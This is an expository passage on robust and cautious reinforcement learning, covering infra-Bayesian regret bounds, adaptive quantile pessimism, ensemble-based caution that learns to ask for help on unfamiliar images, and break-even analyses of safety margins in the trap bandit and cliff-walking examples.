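An agent can be optimistic about which hypothesis is true and still plan for the worst case within it. Kosoy's thesis proposed this combination, and Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, worked out when a computer can do this efficiently. Each hypothesis gives, for every action, a set of outcome distributions that nature may choose from. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and at each step nature picks any distribution that the true one allows.

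Their simplest algorithm works in blocks. The agent repeats one action for a whole block, averages the outcomes, and checks whether the average fits its current model of what nature can do. If it doesn't, the agent enlarges the model to include that average. For the next block, the agent picks an action the model doesn't yet cover or, if there is none, the action with the best worst case under the model.

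The agent starts with almost no assumptions about what nature can do and adds only what it has seen nature do. A designer who builds an uncertainty set from data instead starts with everything the data cannot rule out. In the two-armed test, an agent that assumed only what it had seen, and did not know the ranges, would try both arms. If arm 1 gave a reward of 0.7, the agent would stay with it until nature lowered the reward to 0.3. From then on it would value arm 1 at 0.3, so nature could not exploit it the same way again.

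The block algorithm's regret over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3). A refined version achieves √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time. This holds when rewards are linear, the actions and outcomes each form a ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of this setting are NP-hard.

Simpler exploration also works if efficiency does not matter. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof for an agent that usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others at a rate that falls towards zero but never reaches it. Nature can make a bad action look good for a while, but only by giving it high rewards. Once the action's average drops below what the best action guarantees, the agent switches.

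These guarantees measure regret against the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, not against the best action in the environment the agent faces. In the two-armed test this benchmark is 0.4 per step, so an agent that pulls arm 2 and receives 0.4 has no regret, even if arm 1 would have given 0.7 every time. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that their benchmark is easier to match than the best choice in hindsight.

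The guarantees also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one first move leads permanently to the best possible outcome and another leads permanently to the worst, and two hypotheses disagree about which is which. No agent can then have low regret under both hypotheses. According to the post, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do when such traps may exist.

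### Paying for information

A designer can sometimes invest money, time or computation in reducing uncertainty about a model, instead of letting the agent gather information by trial and error. Delage and Mannor (2007) propose a cost-effective exploration strategy for such cases in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, and combine it with the percentile criterion.

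The value of information depends heavily on the agent's objective. Suppose the risky mean m is uniform between 0.3 and 0.9, and the agent could learn its exact value before choosing. It would then get the larger of m and 0.5, which averages 0.633. An agent that maximises expected value gets 0.6 without the information, so it would give up as much as 0.033 per step to have it. A pure worst-case agent would give up nothing, because m might turn out to be below 0.5, in which case it would get the same 0.5 as it would without the information.

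An agent that weighs both the expected value and the worst case can value the information more than an agent that considers only one of them. With a weight of 2/3 on the expected value and 1/3 on the worst case, the agent gets 0.5 without the information and 0.589 with it, so it would give up as much as 0.089 per step to get it. It avoids the risky action when uninformed, so it has more to gain from learning that the action is good.

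Under the percentile criterion, knowing m has no value in this example. If m exceeds some level with 95 per cent confidence, an agent that knows m can secure the larger of that level and 0.5 with the same confidence, but it could have secured that much without knowing m. The information does have value when there are several unknowns. If the agent makes ten such choices, each with its own independent m, the total it can reach with 95 per cent confidence is about 5.1 without the information and 5.7 with it.

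Buying enough observations to free the stuck learner is worthwhile only if they are cheap or the agent will run for a long time. The learner needs 164 more observations. At γ = 0.9, the extra 0.1 per step is worth 1 in total, so each observation would have to cost less than about 0.006, even if the designer were sure the average would stay at 0.6.

### Caution that changes during learning

Another remedy is to start cautious and become less so. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) does this with a single setting, the quantile level α. The agent knows the rewards and has a Bayesian belief about the transition probabilities. When it computes the value of an action, it replaces the expected value of the next state with the α-quantile of that expected value under its belief. A low α makes the agent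 pessimistic and a high α makes it optimistic.

With enough data, the quantile shifts the average next value by about

z × (standard deviation of the next value) / √(number of visits),

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. It is −1.28 for α = 0.1, zero for α = 0.5 and 1.28 for α = 0.9. In the stop-or-continue problem from earlier, the next state is worth 1.3 on average with a standard deviation of 2.1, and the agent should continue if the average is above 1.11. After 21 visits, the agent values the next state at about 0.71 with α = 0.1 and at 1.89 with α = 0.9. The cautious agent would need about 200 visits before it continued, and it will not get them by stopping.

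Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap and prove that it can last forever. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of c at every step. A test action gives no reward but reveals whether the environment is good or bad. In a good environment, one further action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. Suppose γ is 0.9, c is 0.5 and the probability of a good environment is 0.8. Playing safe is then worth 5. Testing first is worth 8.1 in a good environment and 4.5 in a bad one, or 7.38 on average. An agent with α at or below 0.2 still plays safe. It learns nothing from the safe action, so its belief and its choice never change.

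Their method lets α vary with the stage of learning and with how often the agent has tried each action in each state:

α = max{1 − δ × (relative visits) × ln(2k)/√k, α_min}.

Here k is the number of times the agent has updated its belief and recomputed its policy, which it does with probability 1 − γ after each step. Relative visits are the number of visits to this state-action pair divided by the average over all pairs, with an unvisited pair treated as having one visit. The designer chooses δ and the floor α_min, which are 1 and 0.2 in the table.

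| Update k | α for a pair with average visits | α for a pair with half the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The agent is thus least cautious about the actions it knows least about. This draws it towards them, but the early caution then applies mainly to familiar actions. With δ = 1, by the tenth update the agent is already optimistic about a pair with half the average number of visits. A larger δ prolongs the caution and adds a proportional amount to the regret.

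Song and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √T over T steps, whether they measure it against the best policy for the true environment or against the best policy at the cautious level α_min. Both results hold on average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so they do not guarantee low regret in any particular environment.

They tested the method where exploration is necessary and where it is harmful. The first test was RiverSwim, a chain of 6 or 10 states with a tiny reward of 0.005 at the starting end and the main reward at the far end. On the short chain, an agent with α fixed at 0.1 stayed near the start, while one with α fixed at 0.5 reached the far end more often. On the long chain, agents with α fixed at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start. An α of 0.5 is roughly neutral, so removing the pessimism was not enough to make the agent explore. The adaptive agent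 reached the far end sooner than posterior sampling, a standard method in which the agent draws one model at random from its belief and acts as if it were true.

The test used a version of FrozenLake on a 4 × 4 grid. On ordinary squares, the agent moves as intended half the time and slips sideways otherwise. Falling into a hole does not end the run, but the agent then has only a 0.2 probability of getting out at each step. One square offers a shortcut towards the goal that drops the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 in one setting and 0.9 in the other. The agent has to learn these probabilities.

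The adaptive agent had lower regret than posterior sampling by both measures, and so did all the fixed levels when regret was measured against the best policy for the true environment. Early on, posterior sampling often draws a model in which the shortcut looks safe. Lowering the fixed level from 0.5 to 0.3, which makes the agent more cautious, generally improved results, but lowering it further to 0.1 could make them worse. The return that a policy would exceed with 90 per cent probability under the agent's current belief was also generally highest for the adaptive agent.

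An agent that falls into one of these holes loses five steps on average, so it can learn about the shortcut by trying it without losing much. If the holes were permanent, an agent that grew more optimistic about rarely tried actions could lose everything its early caution had saved.

### Learning a robust policy online

The adaptive agent is cautious while it learns but ultimately aims for the best policy in the true environment. In online robust learning, the agent aims for the policy with the best worst-case value and has to find it by exploring the nominal environment. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, describe the main obstacle as an information deficit. In the worst case, the agent may reach states that it hardly ever visits in training, yet it has to know how to act there.

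Earlier methods avoided the problem by assuming that the worst case always leads to a known failure state, or that the agent already had a policy that visits everything. Ghosh and colleagues instead have the agent plan for the worst case while being optimistic about what it has not yet measured. Their algorithm estimates the worst-case value of each action, adds a bonus that is larger for less familiar actions, and follows the policy that looks best with the bonus included.

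For chi-square sets of radius σ, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best worst-case value is of the order

H⁵(1 + σ)SA / ε²,

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. No algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For a grid with 16 states, four actions, episodes of ten steps, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 7 million steps, leaving out constants. For Kullback-Leibler sets, the guarantee has an additional factor of exp(2H²), which is nearly 10⁸⁷ for episodes of ten steps. The lower bound for these sets does not contain that factor, so it may come from the method of proof.

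Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets also remove much of the information deficit, because they only reweight outcomes that can occur under the nominal model. Ghosh and colleagues chose them partly for this reason, and note that the deficit can arise with total-variation sets. Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets make exploration easiest, but they don't protect against outcomes missing from the training environment.

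Song and colleagues object that the bonuses in such methods are largest at the start, when the agent knows least, and can outweigh the worst-case values in its choices. Even if the agent eventually learns a robust policy, the policies it follows before then may not be robust. The regret in these guarantees includes those early policies, but each is measured by its worst-case value over a set of environments around the nominal one. The guarantees do not limit how much the agent can lose in any single episode while it explores.

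## Learning when to ask for help or slow down

The agents in the previous section judged how familiar an action was by counting how often they had tried it. Counting doesn't work for images, because an agent rarely sees the same one twice. It needs another way to recognize, for example, that a picture of a shoe is unlike the handwritten digits it trained on. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement among many neural networks that have learned to predict the same rewards. The goal is an agent that acts normally on familiar inputs and cautiously on unfamiliar ones, without a designer telling it which actions are safe.

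### Drawing reward functions from an ensemble

A network trained on familiar examples also makes predictions for unfamiliar inputs, but the examples do not settle what those predictions should be. Two networks that start from different random weights can fit the same data equally well and still extrapolate differently. The method trains a large collection of such networks, an ensemble, and treats each one as a plausible reward function:

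1. Train 2,000 networks to predict rewards, each with its own starting weights and its own ordering of the training data.
2. Start with a random policy, draw N of the networks, and compute the policy's value under each.
3. Average the rewards predicted by the k networks under which the policy does worst.
4. Shift the policy towards the actions that do better than it does under this average.
5. Draw N new networks and repeat from there, for 100 rounds in all.

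The agent can do this for an image it has never seen, because the networks supply the rewards.

The ratio of k to N sets the level of caution. In the choice between a safe 0.5 and a risky action whose mean is uniform between 0.3 and 0.9, the k-of-N rule values the risky action at

0.3 + 0.3(k + 1)/(N + 1).

The value is 0.60 for 10-of-10 (the average), 0.46 for 5-of-10, 0.35 for 1-of-10 and 0.33 for 1-of-20. Only the 10-of-10 agent takes the risky action. As N grows with k/N fixed, the rule approaches CVaR at that fraction.

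### Digits, clothes and letters

In the main test, the agent sees one of 60,000 handwritten digits and chooses among eleven actions. Ten are guesses at the digit, which earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. The agent knows the actions only by number, so it can learn that the eleventh is safe only from its constant reward.

After training, Mohammedalamen and colleagues showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. They computed the cautious policy once for all the new images together and once for each image separately. The ordinary agent takes the action for which a single network predicts the highest reward. The table shows how often each agent asked for help.

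| New images | Ordinary | 1-of-20, all images together | 1-of-20, each image separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

The two versions of the cautious policy differ so much because a network whose predictions are too low for a shoe may have predictions that are too high for a shirt. Suppose the networks' predictions for the best-looking label average 0.6 on each image, with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a single image, the lowest of 20 predictions is then about 0.04 on average, well below the 0.25 for asking for help. But if the errors are independent across 10,000 images, even the network with the lowest average prediction of the 20 averages about 0.59, and the agent keeps guessing. Computing a separate policy for each image has the same effect as a rectangular set, because the worst networks can differ from one image to the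 next.

When the 1-of-20 policy did not ask for help with a letter, it was usually a letter that looks like a digit, such as o, s, i, l, j or z.

### Why caution costs so little on familiar digits

All the policies correctly classified between 96.9 and 99.4 per cent of familiar test digits. The table gives the results when the agent computes a separate policy for each digit, the setting in which caution reduces performance most. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

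| Policy | Correct | Asks for help | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 99.39% | 0.02% | 0.59% | 0.994 |
| 5-of-10 | 99.07% | 0.41% | 0.52% | 0.992 |
| 1-of-10 | 97.95% | 1.72% | 0.33% | 0.984 |
| 1-of-20 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% | 0.976 |

The most cautious policy loses 0.018 in average reward but makes about half as many errors as the 10-of-10 policy. When one policy covers all the digits, the loss falls to 0.0004.

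The preprint *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) explains that robustness reduces nominal performance only slightly because the networks agree about familiar digits. If 20 networks make nearly the same prediction, the lowest is close to the average and leads to the same action. By the inequality from the first section, the loss in nominal performance must then be small too. Using a fixed radius for every input would not guarantee this.

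The networks must also all predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, even when the image shows a shoe. According to the preprint, they do so because training usually favours small weights. Predicting a constant reward requires no information from the image, so the weights that connect the image to that prediction shrink towards zero, leaving a constant of 0.25. The predictions for the ten labels depend on the image, so they can differ between networks when the image is unfamiliar.

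The loss in average reward also depends on the reward for asking for help. If that reward is 0.1, the 1-of-20 policy never asks for help on familiar digits and loses about 0.006. If it is 0.5, the policy asks for help on 7.6 per cent of them and loses 0.032.

### When no action is always safe

A designer could have solved the first task by adding a detector for unfamiliar images and having the agent ask for help whenever it went off. The second task has no help action. Correctly naming digit a earns a reward of a + 1, and choosing that label wrongly loses (a + 2)/9. A wrong "zero" therefore loses 0.22 and a wrong "nine" loses 1.22, while a random guess has the same expected reward of −0.1 whichever label the agent picks. On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose lower labels than the less cautious policies, so they risked less on each guess. The difference was smaller on letters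 when one policy covered them all.

In a third task, help is only sometimes available, and an extra input indicates when it is. Asking for help when it is available gives a reward of 0.05, which is better than any wrong label and worse than any right one. Asking when it is unavailable brings a penalty of 1.22. On unfamiliar images, the cautious policies asked for help much more often than the others when it was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose low labels instead.

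Here, unlike before, caution noticeably reduces performance. With a separate policy for each familiar digit, the 1-of-20 policy named 84 per cent correctly when help was available and 89 per cent when it was not, compared with 99 per cent for 10-of-10. This is probably because rewards now range from −1.22 to 10, so small relative errors in the networks can be larger than the differences between cautious actions.

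The last task requires planning ahead. A car drives along a two-lane road on a grid, with a ditch on either side. It earns a reward of 1 for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 for each ditch space it crosses, and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. It can see two spaces ahead but can drive at a speed of three. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also appear on the road in the test.

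The policies with little or no caution almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The more cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some networks had learned to predict a penalty for hitting an obstacle anywhere, while others had associated the penalty with the ditch. If one network in ten predicts the full penalty of 6 for a collision on the road at speed three, and the rest predict none, the average prediction is only 0.6. But a draw of 20 networks has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that predicts the full penalty, so the expected penalty under the 1-of-20 rule is about 5.3.

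Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of the method approach the best k-of-N policy in tasks that never end, such as this one. Their bound on the shortfall is too loose to be useful here. With a discount factor of 0.99, five actions and 100 rounds, it allows a shortfall of more than 40 times the largest possible reward, but two policies can differ by at most twice that reward. The policies' values levelled off early, which is better evidence that 100 rounds are enough.

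### Too little data

To see how caution depends on experience, Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first digit task with 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the training images and a little noise in the rewards. The table shows performance on familiar digits with a separate policy for each image.

| Training images | Correct, 10-of-10 | Correct, 1-of-20 | 1-of-20 asks for help | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
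| 600 | 96.1% | 87.0% | 5.8% | 0.08 |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 88.8% | 9.1% | 0.08 |
| 60,000 | 99.4% | 96.6% | 2.5% | 0.02 |

With 600 images, lowering k did not make the agent ask for help more often on clothing or letters. The networks had not yet learned that asking for help always gives a reward of about 0.25, so the help action looked uncertain too. Lowering k would still reduce performance by 0.08, as with 6,000 images, without adding caution where it was wanted. With 6,000 images, the link between a low k/N and asking for help was even stronger than with the full set.

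The method also takes a lot of computation. Training the 2,000 networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each digit experiment. In the driving task, the method requires known transition probabilities and an exact evaluation of the agent's policy under every network drawn. If the transitions were uncertain as well, the agent would apparently need policies that depend on the whole history, the same difficulty that Xu and Mannor met when tracing the trade-off curve.

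### When extrapolating is right

None of these tests defines a correct reward for unfamiliar inputs, so they show that the agent becomes cautious but not that caution earns more reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) gives an example where caution would have hurt. An agent waters plants in a room but sees its rewards only in the left half. Using a single reward network, it learned to water plants properly on both sides, although it had never seen a reward on the right. An agent that treated the whole right side as dangerous would have let the plants there dry out.

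When the researchers put cacti on the right side, the same kind of agent watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, even though the cacti looked different. The agent never saw the penalty of 1 for watering them.

In a third version, the agent learned about ordinary plants and cacti on the left and then encountered new kinds of plants on the right. The policy based on a single reward network watered one new kind about four times per episode and the others rarely or never. With an ensemble of 500 reward networks, the 1-of-10 policy watered that one kind about a fifth as often, which accounted for most of the reduction in watering new plants. It watered ordinary plants on the right 16 per cent more often than the single-network policy did. The comparison doesn't measure whether the new plants needed water.

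### Networks that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between the networks shows only where they learned different things. Suppose someone swapped the rewards for naming 3 and 8 after training. The images would look the same, and all 2,000 networks would still confidently predict the old rewards, so the agent would have no reason to ask for help.

Later tests of ensembles as warning signals have mostly looked at changes in transitions, which the method of Mohammedalamen and colleagues leaves out. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduced nine kinds of fault into a trained agent's flights in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It scored eight warning signals by the probability that a reading after the fault was higher than a reading at the same moment of a normal flight, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ensemble disagreement came fourth, with an average of 0.72.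 The best signal, at 0.87, compared predictions of the next state with the actual one.

A signal with a good score can still raise the alarm late. Disagreement took an average of 132 steps to trigger an alarm, out of the 334 remaining after the fault. The best-scoring signal took 272 steps because its alarm threshold was the highest reading from normal flights. For a fault that changed the effect of the main engine, the best of the eight signals scored only 0.64.

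Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a case where disagreement between networks fell as their predictions got worse. They trained three networks to predict what a simulated robot would see next as it pushed a block, then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs, went off in only 2 per cent of slippery ones. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13 per cent.

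The networks received three recent frames, enough to show the block sliding further than it should. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, which removed all signs of motion. The prediction error changed by less than 3 per cent, even on the slippery floor, so the networks had hardly been using the motion. Adding more varied networks would not help if they all failed to use the same evidence.

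The experiment covers one task, and its networks were trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the published model they copied. But the published model ignored the block's motion too. In familiar conditions, disagreement did predict single-step error, with a rank correlation of 0.56, although this fell to 0.22 at 15 steps ahead. Comparing each prediction with the next observation did reveal the slippery floor, which roughly doubled the measured error. This comparison is possible only after the agent has acted, so it can prompt the agent to slow down but cannot prevent the first mistake.

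### Asking an expert the agent has never met

In the digit task, the agent could learn what help was worth because every training image came with a help reward. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which a novice masters its training tasks alone and meets an expert only in a new environment. At each step, the novice decides whether to act or let the expert act, and it can take back control after handing it over. Each step the expert takes reduces the novice's reward by a set fraction of the average reward per step.

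Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including navigation puzzles, video games and robot manipulation. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a reference policy trained directly in the new environment with the expert present. The researchers attribute this gap to the simplicity of the candidate rules rather than to a poor choice among them.

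## Measuring what a safety margin costs on toy benchmarks

Whether a cautious agent outperforms an ordinary one depends heavily on the test. If nothing ever goes wrong, a safety margin can only reduce the agent's reward, but if disasters are common, almost any margin looks worthwhile. To measure both the harm and the benefit, researchers have to run the same agents with and without the danger. Toy benchmarks suit this because researchers can calculate the best possible behaviour and so distinguish losses caused by caution from losses caused by poor learning.

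### A test procedure

A fair comparison can follow these steps:

1. Fix the nominal task, including the rewards, the length of a run and the events that count as a catastrophe.
2. List the changes to the task that will appear in the test, and keep them out of training.
3. Tune every agent with the same number of trial settings, then freeze the settings.
4. Run all the agents on the same random seeds, in the nominal task and under each change.
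5. For each condition, report the mean return, the tail and the rate of catastrophe.

The list of changes should cover more than one part of the task. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five parts that can change: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions take effect, the transitions and the rewards. When they tested three standard learning algorithms on a gridworld, the ranking depended on which part they changed. The size of each change matters too. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) warns that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect how algorithms compare, so the experimenter should fix those settings before seeing any results.

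*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 robust algorithms and evaluated them over 273 disturbance settings. The kind of error a method was built for did not reliably predict where it did well, so robust methods should be tested against other kinds of error too. On average the robust methods beat the standard ones, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew.

A safety margin can only lower performance on the nominal task, so a designer who tunes a robust learner's radius there will tend to shrink it to zero. The designer therefore needs to tune on altered versions of the task that differ from those used in the test.

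A random seed is a number that determines the random draws in a simulation. Two agents tested on the same seeds face the same random events, so subtracting their scores cancels much of the luck. Suppose scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 10, but the difference between two agents on the same seed has a standard deviation of 2. Without shared seeds, the experimenter would need 50 times as many runs to measure the difference equally well. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment. With a single seed for both, an agent that uses more random numbers to set up its neural network would start in a different simulated world from the other agent.

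The tail can be measured as a low percentile of the returns or as the average of the worst few per cent. The catastrophe rate needs its own column because a mean return does not distinguish catastrophes from harmless failures. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses small grids where reaching the goal earns 1, stepping on lava loses 1 and running out of time earns 0. An agent that reaches the goal in 75 per cent of grids and steps on lava in the rest averages 0.5, the same as an agent that reaches the goal in half of them and runs out of time in the rest. The study therefore reports the share of grids solved and the share ending in lava separately, and treats running out of time as an acceptable failure.

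### The break-even probability

Suppose a safety margin costs c in a safe world and saves L in a dangerous one, and the world is dangerous with probability p. Keeping the margin changes the average return by

pL − (1 − p)c,

which is positive when

p > c / (c + L).

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that yields 0.5 and a risky action whose mean is 0.6 in a safe world and 0.3 in a dangerous one. The safe action yields 0.1 less than the risky one in the safe world and 0.2 more in the dangerous one, so it is better on average if the probability of danger is above 1/3. This matches the weighted sum, which favors the safe action when the weight on the nominal model is below 2/3.

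A designer can often use the rule without a precise estimate of p. If the break-even probability is 4 per cent and every plausible estimate of p is above 10 per cent, the margin is worth keeping. A pure worst-case learner does not make this comparison.

The rule is about averages, so L has to include all the harm a disaster would cause. If the reward function leaves out some of that harm, the calculated break-even probability is too high and the designer will drop margins that are worth keeping.

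### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built a test that shows both sides of the trade-off between nominal performance and robustness. Their infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities where it can and plans for the worst case elsewhere. It repeatedly chooses between two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm carries a trap that occasionally gives −1,000. A trap probability of 1 per cent and runs of 100 pulls reproduce the published regrets. The average rewards per pull are then:

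| World | Better arm | Worse arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Risky | 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 | 0.3 | −9.6 |

Choosing the worse arm is the safety margin. It costs 0.4 per pull in a safe world and saves 9.6 in a risky one, so the break-even probability of a risky world is

0.4 / (0.4 + 9.6) = 0.04.

The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents that do assign one. The greedy agent picks the arm with the highest expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling). Regret here is the sum of the expected losses from each pull, so every pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 whether or not the trap goes off.

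| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
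| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The median regret of 9.6 equals one pull of the trapped arm, which even a cautious agent can hardly avoid because the arms look alike at first. The 95th percentile of 144 equals 15 pulls, which happens when early rewards happen to make the worse arm look better.

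The greedy Bayesian with the 1 per cent prior pulls the trapped arm about 63 times in a typical run. It has little reason to stop until the trap goes off, which has a 63 per cent chance of happening within 100 pulls, close to the catastrophe rate in the table. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically takes the worse arm on 99 of its 100 pulls, and 99 × 0.4 is 39.6.

The break-even rule also applies to whole runs. Based on the medians, caution lowers the return by 39.2 in mostly safe worlds and raises it by 600 in mostly risky ones, so it breaks even when the probability of a mostly risky world is about 6 per cent. This is higher than 4 per cent because the incautious agent usually abandons the trapped arm after one catastrophe, which leaves less loss for the margin to prevent.

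The last rows of the table make the incautious agents look better than they are, because when only one world in a hundred is risky, neither the median nor the 95th percentile reflects what happens in the risky ones. The greedy Bayesian would lose about 600 in such a world, which adds about 6 to its average regret. Its average is therefore several times its median of 0.4, though still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6.

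The 4 per cent threshold also depends on the penalty the experimenters chose for the trap. If the trap gives −D instead of −1,000, the break-even probability is 40/D. A penalty of 100 would raise the threshold to 40 per cent, and a penalty of 10,000 would lower it to 0.4 per cent.

### What the baselines support

According to the paper's title, infra-Bayesian agents "outperform classical RL for worst-case robustness". In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent did better than two agents that began 99 per cent sure the world was safe when it was almost always risky. Aryal and colleagues point out that it exactly matched the greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and did so without committing to a probability of danger.

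No arm is better in a risky world than in a safe one, so the worst case is always the risky world, and the infra-Bayesian agent acts like a Bayesian who is certain of danger. The experiment therefore compares a very high prior for danger with a very low one. A greedy Bayesian prefers the arm that looks worse whenever it assigns danger a probability above 4 per cent, so a prior of 10 or 50 per cent would have made it about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

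A more even test would also include a Bayesian who makes the opposite mistake and is 99 per cent sure of danger in a mostly safe world. That agent would lose about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent does there. A Bayesian who started at 50 per cent could not learn within one run that the world was safe. Lowering its probability of danger to 4 per cent would take more than 300 pulls of the better arm without a catastrophe, and a run has only 100.

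The infra-Bayesian agent also had an advantage over its rivals because its set of hypotheses gave full weight to the danger the experimenters had planted. If the designer had left the trap out of that set, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the better arm. The baselines did not include Q-learning or an existing robust learner that used the same set of possible worlds, so the test cannot show what the infra-Bayesian approach adds to plain worst-case planning.

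The result supports a narrower but still useful claim. If a designer might badly underestimate a danger, planning for the worst case prevents a very large loss but lowers performance in safe worlds by a known amount. Aryal and colleagues themselves ask how much performance is lost, and they include the mostly safe condition to answer this.

### Walking beside a cliff

Cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is a well-known small example of a safety margin. The agent crosses a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

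The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps: one up, eleven across and one down. A path along the top row takes 17. If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, the 4 extra steps are wasted.

Suppose instead that on each step beside the cliff the agent slips over the edge with probability s. Compared with the short path, the longer path loses 4 on a trip where the agent would not have fallen and gains 100 − 4 = 96 on a trip where it would have. The two paths therefore break even when the probability of a fall is 4 / (4 + 96), or 4 per cent per trip. The short path has ten squares beside the cliff, so the break-even value of s is about 0.4 per cent per step. Counting the steps the agent repeats after a fall lowers this figure only slightly.

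Even this overstates how much nominal performance a safety margin sacrifices, because a 15-step path runs one row back from the edge. An agent on that path falls only if it slips twice, which is very unlikely at low slip rates. The path is 2 steps longer than the one along the edge, and its expected return matches that path's at a slip rate of about 0.2 per cent.

Q-learning and a close relative, SARSA, choose different paths here. The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the sequence of data that it uses in each update. Both learners explore by taking a random action some of the time, and they differ in how they value the next state s′:

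Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a)
SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning values each square as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. The edge is harmless under that assumption, so Q-learning learns the 13-step path. SARSA's values account for the agent's random moves. The agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time and has four directions to choose from, so it steps towards the cliff by accident on 2.5 per cent of its steps. That is about six times the break-even rate, so SARSA learns a path further from the edge.

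An agent that walked along the edge at this exploration rate would fall on about 22 per cent of its attempts. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning collected less reward during training than SARSA, although it had learned the edge path, which is best without exploration. If the exploration rate gradually falls to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge path. By the calculation above, SARSA should learn this path rather than the top row once the agent explores on fewer than about 1.6 per cent of its steps.

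The ranking therefore depends on how the experimenter scores the agents. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with random exploration and then evaluate them without it. Without exploration, the edge path earns −13 and the top row −17, so the agent that did worse in training scores higher in evaluation.

Neither SARSA nor Q-learning optimizes for the worst case. SARSA accounts for the random moves it made during training, in proportion to how often it made them. If the ground were slippery during training, Q-learning would account for the slipping too, because it would be part of the transition probabilities. But if the ground became slippery only after training, SARSA would benefit from its safety margin by luck, and only if it had explored enough to learn one.

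A robust learner does not automatically keep its distance from the cliff. Under the contamination rule, nature can send the agent to any state from any square. If the bottom of the cliff is one of those states, the top row is no safer than the edge, and the longer path only adds steps on which the agent could fall, so the robust learner would take the short path. To get a margin, the designer has to make longer moves harder for nature than shorter ones, as a Wasserstein set does.

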